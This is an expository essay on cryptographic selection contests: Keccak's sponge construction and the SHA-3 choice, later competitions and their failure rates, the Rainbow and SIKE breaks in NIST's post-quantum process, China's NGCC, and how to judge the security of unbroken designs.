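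Hal Finney, a developer of PGP, asked how many of the other candidates could have met that requirement at a competitive speed (Finney (2009), in *MD6 withdrawn from SHA-3 competition*). NIST did not adopt the requirement. MD6's designers withdrew it because it failed a test they had set themselves, while rivals with weaker arguments for their security stayed in the competition.

### How a sponge works

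Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen (a co-designer of AES), Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche designed Keccak. They built it from one fixed permutation, a reversible way of scrambling 1,600 bits without a key. A method called the sponge construction turns this permutation into a hash function.

The sponge divides the 1,600 bits, called the state, into two parts. The outer part has *r* bits, and *r* is called the rate. The inner part has *c* bits, and *c* is called the capacity. For a 256-bit fingerprint, Keccak uses a rate of 1,088 and a capacity of 512. Hashing a message takes three steps:

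1. **Preparation.** The program sets the state to zero, pads the message and cuts it into blocks of *r* bits.
2. **Absorbing.** It XORs the first block into the outer part and applies the permutation to the whole state. It does the same with every other block.
3. **Squeezing.** It reads the fingerprint from the outer part. If the user wants more than *r* bits, it applies the permutation again and reads more.

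A message of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, fills eight blocks and takes eight applications of the permutation. A higher rate makes hashing faster because each application handles more of the message. But the rate and capacity must add up to 1,600 bits, so raising the rate lowers the capacity, and security depends on the capacity.

An attacker can change the outer part by choosing message blocks, but can't change the inner part directly. If the attacker finds two messages that leave the same *c* bits in the inner part, the outer parts may still differ, but the attacker can choose the next block of each message to cancel that difference. The two states are then identical and produce the same output. By the birthday bound, finding such a pair takes about 2^(*c*/2) applications of the permutation.

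The designers proved that no generic attack can do much better. Here a generic attack means one that would work with any permutation, because it doesn't use the details of this one. Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2009), in *Keccak sponge function family main document*, give the limit on its chance of success after *N* applications of the permutation as

1 − exp(−*N*(*N* + 1) / 2^(*c*+1)),

which is close to *N*² / 2^(*c*+1) while *N* is well below 2^(*c*/2). With a capacity of 512 and 2^128 applications, the chance is at most about 2^-257. It rises to about 39 per cent when *N* reaches 2^(*c*/2).

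The proof covers every way of telling the sponge from a random oracle, so it rules out all generic attacks, including those nobody has thought of. For example, it rules out an attack that works against SHA-256. The fingerprint of SHA-256 is its entire final state, so anyone who has the fingerprint of a message and knows the message's length can continue the calculation to get the fingerprint of a longer message, even without knowing how the original began. This doesn't work against a sponge because it never reveals the inner part of its state.

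The proof guarantees preimage resistance only up to 2^(*c*/2), where *c* is the capacity, so meeting NIST's target of 2^*n* for an *n*-bit fingerprint requires a capacity of 2*n* bits. The designers therefore chose 512 bits for a 256-bit fingerprint and 1,024 bits for a 512-bit one.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that the permutation is ideal, meaning picked at random from all the permutations of 1,600-bit strings, but Keccak's permutation is a short public program. *Beyond Conventional Security in Sponge-Based Authenticated Encryption Modes*, by Jovanovic, Luykx and colleagues, points out that results of this kind leave out the properties of the underlying permutation. Only cryptanalysis can show whether the program has patterns that an attacker could use.

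The program arranges the state as a five-by-five grid of 64-bit words. In each round it XORs every bit with the sums of two nearby columns, then rotates the words by fixed amounts and moves them around the grid. Next it replaces each bit *x* with *x* ⊕ ((NOT *y*) AND *z*), where *y* and *z* are the next two bits in the same row. This AND is the only nonlinear operation. Finally it XORs a constant into one word so that the rounds differ.

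All five finalists had proofs relating the security of the whole function to that of its components, so the proofs did little to help NIST choose among them.

### Six more rounds for Keccak

Keccak entered the competition with 18 rounds. In 2009 Aumasson and Willi Meier, two of the four designers of the rival candidate BLAKE, found a distinguisher for 16 rounds of Keccak's permutation.

The distinguisher exploits the simplicity of the nonlinear step. Each output bit of a round is a formula that multiplies at most two input bits together, so its degree is 2. The degree can at most double with each round, so it is at most 4 after two rounds and 1,024 after ten. If a formula has degree *d* and an analyst tries every setting of *d* + 1 of its input bits, the XOR of all the results is always zero. Aumasson and Meier started in the middle of the permutation and calculated in both directions, which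 let them describe sets of about 2^1024 inputs that XOR to zero and whose outputs after 16 rounds also XOR to zero.

The distinguisher doesn't help anyone find a collision or a preimage. It takes 2^1024 operations, the square of the 2^512 needed for the generic preimage attack on the largest version of Keccak. But the designers had decided not to accept any structural distinguisher for the permutation, because the proof assumes an ideal one. Eighteen rounds would have left a margin of only two rounds against this distinguisher, so they increased the number of rounds to 24.

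Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2010) credit Christina Boura and Anne Canteaut with extending the attack to all 18 rounds slightly later, although Aumasson has since described the original attack as covering them all. The extended version took 2^1370 operations. By the time NIST chose a winner, analysts also had a distinguisher for the full 24-round permutation. It took 2^1579 operations, or about one two-millionth of the 2^1600 possible inputs. Nobody proposed adding rounds in response. Aumasson, who helped to invent the technique, now calls it "arguably the most contrived and meaningless type of attack ever".

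The extra rounds made each application of the permutation take a third longer. The designers also raised the rate for 256-bit fingerprints from 1,024 to 1,088 bits, which recovered a little of the speed. Hashing a long message still took about 25 per cent longer than before.

### Why NIST chose Keccak

*Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) compared the finalists using the attacks most like real collisions. The margin below is the percentage of rounds that no such attack had reached.

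| Function | Rounds attacked | Margin | Could anyone run the attack? | Depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE | 4 of 14 | 71% | Yes | High |
| Grøstl | 6 of 10 | 40% | No | Very high |
| JH | 26 of 42 | 38% | No | Low |
| Keccak | 5 of 24 | 79% | Yes | Medium |
| Skein | 32 of 72 | 56% | No | High |
| SHA-2, for comparison | 24 of 64 | 62% | Yes | Medium |

Three of the five finalists had a smaller margin than SHA-2, the standard they were meant to back up. The comparison is rough because the attacks on Keccak and SHA-2 applied to the whole hash function, while those on the other four finalists applied only to the component that processes a single block and gave the attacker more control over its input. The figure for Keccak also counts near-collisions, in which the two fingerprints agree in most but not all of their bits.

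The margins also depended on changes the designers had made during the competition. With its original 18 rounds, Keccak would have had a margin of 72 per cent, almost the same as BLAKE's. BLAKE's margin would have been 60 per cent if its team had not increased the rounds from 10 to 14 before the final. After the competition, Aumasson, one of BLAKE's designers, and a largely new team published a faster successor, BLAKE2, whose 256-bit version went back to 10 rounds. They needed no new argument for the original number, which suggests that the extra four rounds were mainly meant to reassure the judges.

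Chang and colleagues were most concerned about JH, which had a small security margin even though few people had studied it. Grøstl's small margin partly reflected how much attention it had received. Both were already slow in software, so NIST could not easily add rounds to either.

That left BLAKE, Skein and Keccak. On 64-bit desktop processors, BLAKE and Skein were the fastest finalists. Keccak ran at about half their speed for 256-bit fingerprints and a quarter for 512-bit ones. In dedicated hardware, Keccak had a clear advantage in how much data it could process for a given chip area. It also used no lookup tables, so it avoided the kind of cache attack that NIST had overlooked when it chose AES. Simple software versions of Grøstl, which borrowed the AES S-box, were vulnerable to that attack.

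NIST also wanted a function that differed from SHA-2. BLAKE and Skein, like SHA-2, get their strength from combining addition, rotation and XOR, while Keccak doesn't use addition. A new method of attacking SHA-2 would therefore be more likely to work on BLAKE and Skein than on Keccak. Keccak's designers had listed this difference among its advantages under the heading "Eggs in another basket".

Analysts understood Keccak's unfamiliar design less well, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it had been analysed less thoroughly than BLAKE, Grøstl or Skein. NIST accepted somewhat more uncertainty about Keccak to lower the chance that both of its standards would fail together. That was reasonable for a backup, but it would have been a poor reason for choosing a country's only hash function.

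NIST had expected the winner to be significantly more efficient than SHA-2 or to offer additional features. By the end, it concluded that no finalist offered "really compelling improvements" and that any of the five would have been acceptable.

### The dispute over capacity

In February 2013 Keccak's designers visited NIST to discuss the standard. The two groups agreed on a plan to reduce the capacity, and John Kelsey of NIST presented it at several conferences that year. It would have had these effects:

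| Fingerprint | Capacity submitted | Capacity proposed | Preimage security | Data handled per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 bits | 448 | 256 | 224 bits down to 128 | up 17% |
| 256 bits | 512 | 256 | 256 bits down to 128 | up 24% |
| 384 bits | 768 | 512 | 384 bits down to 256 | up 31% |
| 512 bits | 1,024 | 512 | 512 bits down to 256 | up 89% |

Collision resistance would have stayed the same, because it is already limited to half the fingerprint's length in bits. The designers argued that a hash function is only as strong as its resistance to the easiest attack, so higher preimage resistance slowed it down for no benefit. The Keccak Team's *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) says the team had chosen the larger capacities to meet NIST's requirements and avoid disqualification.

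The plan became controversial that autumn, soon after newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency had influenced a NIST standard. Critics objected that NIST was changing the winner after the competition had ended, and that the result was no longer the function people had analysed. Fairbrother (2013) complained in *Sha3* that the competition should have selected a single hash function, but Keccak's designers regarded their entry as a way of making many, and some of these were far too weak. He thought NIST was probably incompetent rather than malicious.

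The designers replied that nobody had altered the algorithm. Their submission had described the capacity as adjustable, and their published code from 2011 could already produce the proposed versions. They also distinguished between the security level, which the capacity sets, and the safety margin, which comes from the number of rounds. They said that NIST's plan reduced only the security level, and that 128 bits was still "rock-solid".

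They were right that the permutation and the proof had not changed. But analysts had not studied every capacity equally, and a lower capacity lets an attacker control more of the state. Capacity has since made a difference to attacks on versions with fewer rounds. The Keccak Team lists a 2022 paper with the first collision attack on six rounds at a standard setting, a capacity of 256. For the standard functions with larger capacities, the paper's six-round attacks need a quantum computer. The attack on the 256 setting takes 2^123.5 operations and does not threaten the full 24 rounds, but it shows that the critics' objection was technical as well as procedural.

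The change would also have been unfair to other entrants, who had designed their functions to meet the original preimage target. JH was the only finalist without a proof of nearly ideal preimage resistance. For 512-bit fingerprints, its proof guaranteed 256 bits of preimage resistance, a weakness that Chang and colleagues noted in their comparison. Three months after publishing that comparison, NIST presented a plan that gave the winner the same 256-bit level.

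The designers offered a compromise, with a capacity of 512 bits for all four fingerprint lengths. NIST went further and returned to the submitted values in November 2013, as *Some notes on SHA-3* (2014) records. The standard still uses the lower capacity in SHAKE128, one of its two functions that produce output of any length. Users can see from the name that they are getting 128-bit security.

One of the designers said in the mailing-list thread *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3* that early in 2013 they had considered a much larger change, proposing a "Keccak2" with about 12 rounds to compete with BLAKE2. They dropped the idea because it might have sent the wrong message.

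### Two standards and a faster variant

NIST published the SHA-3 standard in August 2015 and reissued the SHA-2 standard the same month. It had started the competition in case SHA-2 was broken, but nobody has found a collision in full SHA-256, and SHA-2 remains the usual choice for certificates and software updates. Most users have not switched to SHA-3 because replacing SHA-2 takes work and brings little or no gain in speed on ordinary processors. The main exceptions are new systems, such as the digital currency Ethereum, which uses a version of Keccak from before the standard, and the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use SHA-3 functions internally.

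Keccak's designers eventually published versions with 12 rounds. TurboSHAKE is the same sponge with half the rounds, so it runs about twice as fast. KangarooTwelve adds a way to split long messages into pieces that a processor can hash at the same time. The designers accepted that 12 rounds gave a smaller margin than 24, but considered it comfortable because the best collision attacks they knew of reached only six rounds. In 2025 both functions appeared in RFC 9861, an internet technical specification.

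By then the designers had changed their view of distinguishers. In 2009 they would not accept a two-round margin against an attack that took 2^1024 operations. A distinguisher of the same type covers 14 rounds, more than KangarooTwelve's permutation has, in about 2^256 operations. But it is useless for finding collisions, and for the faster functions the designers counted only attacks that might lead to a collision.

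## Later competitions and how often their entrants fail

AES and SHA-3 have both held up, but two successes are too few to show how often a public competition picks a bad design. Later competitions have subjected more than 400 other designs to attack, and some of the winners failed. Bernstein (2024) observes in *Cryptographic competitions* that cryptographers usually blame such failures on the algorithm and keep using the process that selected it.

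### Five contests compared

| Contest | Years | Entrants | Rounds | Outcome | Breaks before selection | Breaks after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESSIE | 2000–2003 | 42 | 2 | 17 algorithms, 5 of them existing standards | All 6 stream ciphers | SFLASH (2007); MISTY1, in theory (2015) |
| eSTREAM | 2004–2008 | 34 | 3 | 8 stream ciphers, later 7 | Many, including the first version of F-FCSR | F-FCSR-H, within five months |
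| CAESAR | 2013–2019 | 57 | 4, counting the final | 6 authenticated ciphers | Several, some within weeks | None on a full design |
| Password Hashing Competition | 2013–2015 | 24 | 2 | Argon2 | A few | An attack that saves memory on Argon2i (2016) |
| NIST lightweight contest | 2018–2023 | 57 | 3 | Ascon | Forgeries against some first-round candidates | None on the full design |

NESSIE was a European research project that covered ciphers, hash functions, signatures and several other primitives. Bernstein is not sure it counts as a competition, because it chose so many algorithms. One of them was SFLASH, a signature scheme fast enough for cheap smart cards. In 2007 Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Adi Shamir and Jacques Stern forged SFLASH signatures in minutes on a PC.

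All of NESSIE's stream ciphers failed under analysis, so European cryptographers organised eSTREAM to find better ones. In April 2008 its committee recommended four ciphers for software and four for hardware. One of the hardware ciphers was F-FCSR-H, which its designers had already repaired once after an attack. Martin Hell and Thomas Johansson soon found a way to recover its internal state within seconds on one PC, using a few megabytes of output. The committee withdrew its recommendation of F-FCSR-H in September.

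F-FCSR-H has a 160-bit register and 82 carry bits, which work like the carries in schoolbook addition and are the cipher's only nonlinear part. At each step the cipher feeds one bit of the register back into the rest. If that bit is 0, a carry of 0 stays 0 and a carry of 1 becomes 0 about half the time. A long enough run of zeros clears almost all the carries, and the cipher is then linear until the run ends. It outputs eight bits per step, so about 20 linear steps give 160 equations in the 160 unknown bits. The attacker waits for such a run and solves the equations. Reviewers had missed this attack through three public rounds, though it takes no unusual mathematics.

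Argon2 had been public for much less time when it won. A password-hashing function is deliberately slow and uses a lot of memory, so that a thief with a stolen database can test only a few guesses at a time. The designers of Argon entered it in 2014 and replaced it with a new design, Argon2, after the organisers had named nine finalists. Argon2 won about six months later. In 2016 Dan Boneh, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Stuart Schechter showed that an attacker could compute the single-pass form of one version, Argon2i, with less than a quarter of the intended memory and no loss of speed. The designers then changed how later passes overwrite the memory. The attack does not reveal any passwords, but it lets a thief test more guesses at once with the same amount of memory.

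Ascon had far more scrutiny. It is an authenticated cipher, which encrypts a message and also detects tampering. Its designers entered it in CAESAR in 2014, and in 2019 the CAESAR committee named it first choice for small devices. NIST accepted 56 of the 57 designs submitted to its lightweight cryptography contest, reduced them to 32 and then to 10, and chose Ascon in February 2023. By then, analysts had been attacking it for nearly nine years. Their best key-recovery attacks reach 7 of the 12 rounds that prepare its starting state.

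### NIST's post-quantum process

NIST began its largest selection process in 2016, when it asked for public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. It avoided calling the process a competition because it expected to standardize several schemes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Call for proposals |
| December 2017 | NIST accepts 69 of 82 submissions |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates advance, some of them mergers |
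| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four schemes and keeps four more under study |
| August 2024 | First three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST selects HQC |

The first standards were ML-KEM and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices. SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function, but its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes. The fourth scheme selected in 2022, Falcon, was due to follow as FN-DSA. It uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to program without leaking information about the key.

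NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. Its security rests on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random-looking code, so an advance against lattices would not necessarily affect it. The lattice algorithm of November 2026 makes choosing such a backup look wiser. Another code-based candidate, Classic McEliece, is based on a scheme published in 1978 and has a longer record, but its smallest public key is about 261,000 bytes, compared with about 2,200 for HQC.

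NIST wanted more variety than its selected signature schemes offered, so in September 2022 it called for additional ones. It was mainly interested in schemes that did not use structured lattices, especially those with short signatures and fast verification. It accepted 40 of 50 submissions in 2023. Analysts broke several of the accepted schemes within weeks, including EagleSign, KAZ-SIGN and Xifrat1-Sign.I. In October 2024 NIST advanced 14 candidates to a second round. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme in July 2026, during the third round, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a key-recovery attack.

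Designers and attackers met regularly during the post-quantum process. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences from April 2018 to September 2025. Even so, attackers broke two candidates in 2022, more than four years after NIST published them.

### Rainbow falls in a weekend

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and NIST made it a finalist in 2020. In February 2022 Ward Beullens released *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. Its attack recovers a private key in an average of 53 hours for the smallest parameters in Rainbow's second-round submission.

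At that size, the public key is a list of 64 quadratic polynomials in 96 unknowns, over a number system with 16 elements. The signer hashes the message to 64 values and finds values for the 96 unknowns that make the polynomials produce that hash. Anyone can check the answer by substituting it, but finding one is hard if the polynomials are random. The signer's polynomials have a secret structure that lets the signer solve the equations in two layers. It consists of a 32-dimensional set of inputs, *O*, on which all the polynomials are zero, and a 32-dimensional set of outputs, *W*.

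Write *P*(*x*) for the 64 outputs on input *x*. The attack uses the fact that *P*(*v* + *y*) − *P*(*v*) − *P*(*y*) is linear in *y* once *v* is fixed:

1. The attacker picks a random *v* and calls the resulting linear function *L*(*y*).
2. Rainbow's layers guarantee that *L* sends every *y* in *O* into *W*. Since both have 32 dimensions, *L* acts on *O* like a 32-by-32 matrix. A random matrix of this kind is singular about one time in 15, and then some nonzero *y* in *O* satisfies *L*(*y*) = 0.
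3. The attacker doesn't know *O*, but can require *L*(*y*) = 0 anyway. These 64 linear equations leave only 32 of the 96 unknowns free.
4. The attacker looks for a nonzero solution of *P*(*y*) = 0 among the remaining candidates. This means solving 64 quadratic equations in 32 unknowns, which is far easier than the original problem. If there is no solution, the attacker tries another *v*.

A single vector from *O* reveals *W*, and an attacker can then quickly recover the rest of the key. This attack doesn't work on Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, the scheme Rainbow developed from, because it has no second layer and therefore no *W*. Rainbow's designers had added the second layer to make keys and signatures smaller.

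In 2020 Beullens had already published attacks that reduced the estimated work by 20 bits for the smallest parameters and 55 bits for the largest. An improvement of that size after 15 years was a warning that earlier analysts had not understood the structure well. The practical attack followed less than two years later.

### SIKE falls in an hour

SIKE had the smallest keys of any post-quantum encryption candidate, with a 330-byte public key. It was based on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered a key for SIKE's smallest parameters in about an hour on one processor core, and a key for the largest in about 21 hours.

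SIKE uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. When Alice and Bob agree on a key using the smallest parameters, Bob's secret is a walk of 137 small isogenies, with three ways forward at almost every step. That makes about 3^137, or 2^217, possible walks. Bob publishes the curve where the walk ends, and cryptographers still believe that finding a walk between two given curves is hard.

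But Alice and Bob take different secret walks and have to arrive at the same key, so each also publishes where their walk sends two agreed points on the starting curve. Cryptographers had worried about this extra information for years. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to break variants with unusual parameters, though not SIKE itself.

Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, in work unrelated to cryptography. Two elliptic curves together form a two-dimensional surface. An isogeny from such a surface usually leads to one that does not split back into two curves, and Kani's theorem gives conditions under which it does. The attacker guesses a step of Bob's walk and uses the published points to construct an isogeny from a pair of curves. The resulting surface splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong, so the attacker can check the walk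 piece by piece, with at most a few hundred tests instead of 2^217.

The first version of the attack relied on special properties of SIKE's starting curve. Within weeks other mathematicians had removed that restriction, so changing the curve would not have made the scheme secure, and its designers conceded that it was insecure. Isogeny schemes that don't publish the kind of points SIKE did were unaffected. One of them, the signature scheme SQIsign, now runs faster by using Kani's theorem, which the attack also used.

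Both attacks exploited something the designers had added to make the scheme compact or usable, and neither solved the general problem behind its scheme. Beullens did not find a fast way to solve random quadratic equations, and Castryck and Decru's attack can't find a walk between two curves from the curves alone. Years of failed attempts on the general problems were therefore weaker evidence that the schemes were secure than they had seemed.

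### How often the submissions failed

Rainbow and SIKE are the best-known failures because they failed so late. In the 2023 paper *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein counted all known failures among the 2017 submissions. He treated a submission as a failure if its smallest proposed parameters were known to be easier to break than AES-128, the lowest security level NIST had asked for.

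| Group | Submissions | Known failures by late 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Bernstein counts original submissions, so the last group doesn't match NIST's list of 26, which included mergers. The definition of failure is strict, because it groups schemes that need somewhat larger parameters with SIKE. But the table includes only published failures, so the true rates may be higher.

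The first year eliminated the weakest designs, with 21 of the 69 failing. Of the 48 survivors, 12 failed over nearly five years, or about 6 per cent a year. Surviving the first round was therefore some evidence of strength, but a user who picked a survivor at random in early 2019 would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing it fail by the end of 2023.

NIST's choices failed at a higher rate than the survivors as a whole, though they should have done better. One possible reason is that analysts concentrate on the schemes that advance, so flaws in the others stay hidden. Another is that NIST favoured small keys and high speed, which tempt designers to choose parameters with a small security margin. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the first is, the wider group's lower failure rate partly reflects less scrutiny, and the schemes that NIST dropped may be no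 safer than those it chose. Bernstein was also an entrant, and one of his team's schemes, NTRU Prime, lost to the design that became ML-KEM. That doesn't change the counts, but it is a reason to check the definition behind them.

These rates are only a starting point for judging a particular survivor. The submissions fall into a few families, and one new idea can defeat several at once, so the fates of the 48 survivors were not independent. A scheme whose basic design is decades old is also less likely to fail than one published the year before the contest. But a user who knows only that a new public-key scheme got through a year of review has reason to expect a substantial chance of failure. Combining it with an older scheme in a hybrid adds little overhead and protects the user if the new scheme is broken, as long as the older one holds.

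### The first weeks of China's contest

China has started its own contest, the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC). A government body, the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, runs the contest and sets out the rules in *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). The institute announced the program in February 2025 and began accepting public-key schemes and hash functions that October. It also plans to call for block ciphers. Designers could enter until the end of April 2026 and then had two months to update their entries. The institute promises a status report after each round and reserves the right to modify the winners.

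In September 2026 it published 119 candidates. Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' software on the first day, that other researchers broke five designs outright on the second, and that there were 104 public findings in three days. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China had collected 556 findings by the end of the second month. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to discover 63 of these, including 25 rated critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

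Another group, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found more than 30 flaws in over ten of the schemes, according to the Chinese news report *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障* (王, 2026). AsiaOne mentions only three proposals in which the laboratory's model helped find weaknesses.

If a program crashes on a malformed message, its developers can fix it without changing the algorithm, so the number of broken designs is a better measure than the number of findings. That number is five out of 119, or about 4 per cent. By a count that Bernstein and Tanja Lange gave in their talks, analysts attacked eight of the 69 submissions that NIST published in December 2017, or 12 per cent, within about ten days and without AI models like today's. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and some of the eight attacks were only partial. But it gives no reason to think that China's candidates are unusually weak, or that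 AI has made the first breaks arrive much faster. The clearer change is that someone can now check more programs for mistakes in a few days.

### Choices for an organiser

An open call attracts more designs than analysts can study. The first round lasted about 24 days per candidate in the AES competition, six in NIST's post-quantum process and four in the SHA-3 competition. These figures are only a rough guide, because analysts work in parallel and each contest attracted a different number of them. Even so, an organiser with 119 candidates should probably either reject more at the start or plan a longer first round. AI models may help with routine checks, but the attacks by Beullens and by Castryck and Decru succeeded because each found a new way to look at a scheme that experts had studied for years.

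A fixed timetable also favours designs whose flaws take a long time to find. F-FCSR-H was broken within months of winning, and another year of study before the choice would probably have exposed the flaw. Rainbow was broken 17 years after it was published. No contest can last that long, so an organiser has to consider how long people have studied a candidate's underlying design as well as how long the candidate has been in the contest. Ascon did well by this measure because it had already been through CAESAR.

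Organisers also have to decide whether designers may change an entry. A ban on changes may eliminate a good design over a small mistake, but if changes are allowed, earlier analysis may no longer apply. NIST's rule for AES, that most of the earlier analysis must still apply, was a sensible compromise, and Argon2's changes would have broken it. A major change should restart the period of review. NGCC's update window carried little risk because it closed before the candidates were published. Its organiser's right to modify the winners is more worrying, because a change made after selection would come when many analysts had stopped studying the designs.

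Some organisers and designers publish challenge instances, smaller versions of a problem that anyone can try to solve. The LWE Challenge does this for the learning with errors problem. Anhui News' *Chinese Team Breaks International Record in Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that China Telecom Quantum Group and two universities solved two of its instances in August 2026. Such records are useful for setting parameters because they show how much computation the known attacks take in practice.

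Prizes for breaking small versions of a cryptosystem are better at testing estimates for known attacks than at warning of new ones. In 2021 Microsoft offered prizes for breaking two small versions of SIKE. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one that year with a large generic search, which took about as much computation as theory predicted. This supported confidence in SIKE, but a year later Castryck and Decru's program solved both in minutes. The prize for the smaller version could not have revealed the weakness unless somebody had already thought of the attack, though prizes may persuade more people to look.

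Speed tends to decide contests because it is the easiest thing to measure. Bernstein finds that performance requirements played a large and perhaps dominant role in almost every competition he surveys. For example, eSTREAM chose 12 rounds for Bernstein's cipher Salsa20 instead of the 20 he had recommended, and NIST criticized Serpent, the AES runner-up, only for its performance.

The post-quantum process led to a similar disagreement over FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices. NIST praised its conservative design but said it could probably wait, because NIST first wanted a scheme that performed acceptably in widely used applications. It noted that FrodoKEM needs about 20,000 bytes of traffic and close to 2 million processor cycles for each fresh key exchange. Bernstein replies that 2 million cycles take about a millisecond and, by his figures, the traffic is only about 1 per cent of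 a typical web page. NIST has a better case for small devices and for servers that handle many short connections, but for most web browsing the extra time and traffic would be hard to notice.

Early speed measurements can also be wrong by more than the actual differences in speed between ciphers. During the AES competition, Biham reported that Rijndael took 1,276 cycles to encrypt one block on a Pentium, while Schneier and colleagues reported 320 on the same type of processor. Bernstein thinks the most likely reason is that one program was much better written. In NIST's tests, CRYPTON was faster than Rijndael, but with better programs Rijndael was faster. Bernstein suggests naming a few target machines in advance and extending the contest until the measurements settle.

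Bernstein also compares choosing a cipher to choosing a messenger. A commander who doesn't know how quickly a message must arrive will send the fastest runner, but one who knows can send anyone fast enough. Likewise, an organiser could set a minimum speed and choose the design with the largest security margin among those that meet it. This would remove most of the incentive to cut rounds or parameters. It would work only if the organiser based the minimum on real needs, since entrants would otherwise argue about the minimum instead.

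An organiser must also decide how many winners to name. NIST chose one cipher for AES, but CAESAR chose two for each of three uses, and NIST's post-quantum standards deliberately draw on different mathematical problems. Naming more winners gives users alternatives if one is broken, but also makes it more likely that at least one recommended design will fail. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, a list of eight would contain at least one failure about a third of the time. Someone using a single design from the list would still face a 5 per cent risk, while combining two would reduce the risk that both failed to 0.25 per cent. Combining two lattice schemes would give much less protection, because a single advance could defeat both.

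## Deciding whether a lack of attacks means strength or neglect

Public contests leave behind dozens of designs that nobody has broken. Some resisted serious attempts, while others dropped out before anyone studied them closely. Neither kind has a known attack, so anyone judging them has to find out how much work went into looking for one.

### The value of a failed search

Suppose a newly published cipher has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. Suppose also that a capable analyst finds an existing flaw at a rate of 0.1 per year of work, or per expert-year. The chance that *t* expert-years miss a flaw is then e^(-0.1*t*), and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a cipher still has one after *t* expert-years without an attack:

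0.1 × e^(-0.1*t*) / (0.1 × e^(-0.1*t*) + 0.9).

This probability falls from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent after one expert-year, 3.9 per cent after ten and 0.07 per cent after fifty. It stays at 10 per cent if nobody has studied the cipher, even fifty years after publication.

The table compares these figures with three less favourable cases.

| Expert-years without an attack | Original assumptions | Flaws ten times harder to find | Three in ten flaws beyond known methods | Half of finders keep quiet |
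|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Analysts read the same papers and tend to try the same methods. If known methods can't find three in ten of the possible flaws, the chance that a cipher has a flaw never falls below 3.2 per cent, however long the analysts work. A new tool can find flaws that decades of earlier work would have missed. For this reason, *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that cryptographers must keep reassessing the confidence built up over years of cryptanalysis.

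The last column covers attackers who keep their results secret, as government cryptographers once did with differential cryptanalysis. Users of the cipher are at greater risk than the percentage shows, because an attacker who has secretly found a flaw may already be using it.

Unpublished failed attacks have the opposite effect. If analysts have spent fifty expert-years on a cipher but outsiders know of only five, the outsiders will put the chance of a flaw at 6.3 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent. Aumasson writes that established symmetric designs have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished.

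Nobody knows the true rates, so the formula can't give a reliable percentage for a real cipher. But it shows that a cipher's age matters much less than how hard, and in how many different ways, people have tried to break it.

### Merkle-Hellman and GOST

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes in 1978. It used the knapsack problem, in which one must find the numbers on a list that add up to a given total. The problem is hard in general, but easy if each number is larger than the sum of those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 15. The owner disguises an easy list by multiplying each number by a secret multiplier and taking the remainder modulo a secret modulus. With a multiplier of 17 and a modulus of 31, the public list is 3, 20, 26, 7. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 as 3 + 26 + 7 = 36. The owner multiplies 36 by 11, which reverses the multiplication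 by 17, and takes the remainder modulo 31 to get 24. Since 24 = 2 + 7 + 15, the message is 1011.

Merkle offered $100 for a break, and Adi Shamir won it in 1982. Shamir realised that an attacker doesn't need the owner's multiplier and modulus, because any pair that turns the public list into an easy one works. He found such a pair using Hendrik Lenstra's new algorithm for solving inequalities in whole numbers. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version that applied the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell won that prize in 1984 by breaking a version that applied it 40 times, which took about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

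GOST, a Soviet block cipher with a 256-bit key and 32 rounds, went unbroken for much longer. It became a standard in 1989. In 2010 Axel Poschmann, San Ling and Huaxiong Wang wrote that extensive analysis had found no weaknesses. An international standards body was considering the cipher at the time, which gave analysts a new reason to study it. In February 2011 Takanori Isobe presented the first attack on the full cipher with a single unknown key. It takes about 2^224 operations. Nicolas Courtois and Michał Misztal soon published a different attack, and Itai Dinur, Orr Dunkelman and Shamir then found one that takes 2^192 operations.

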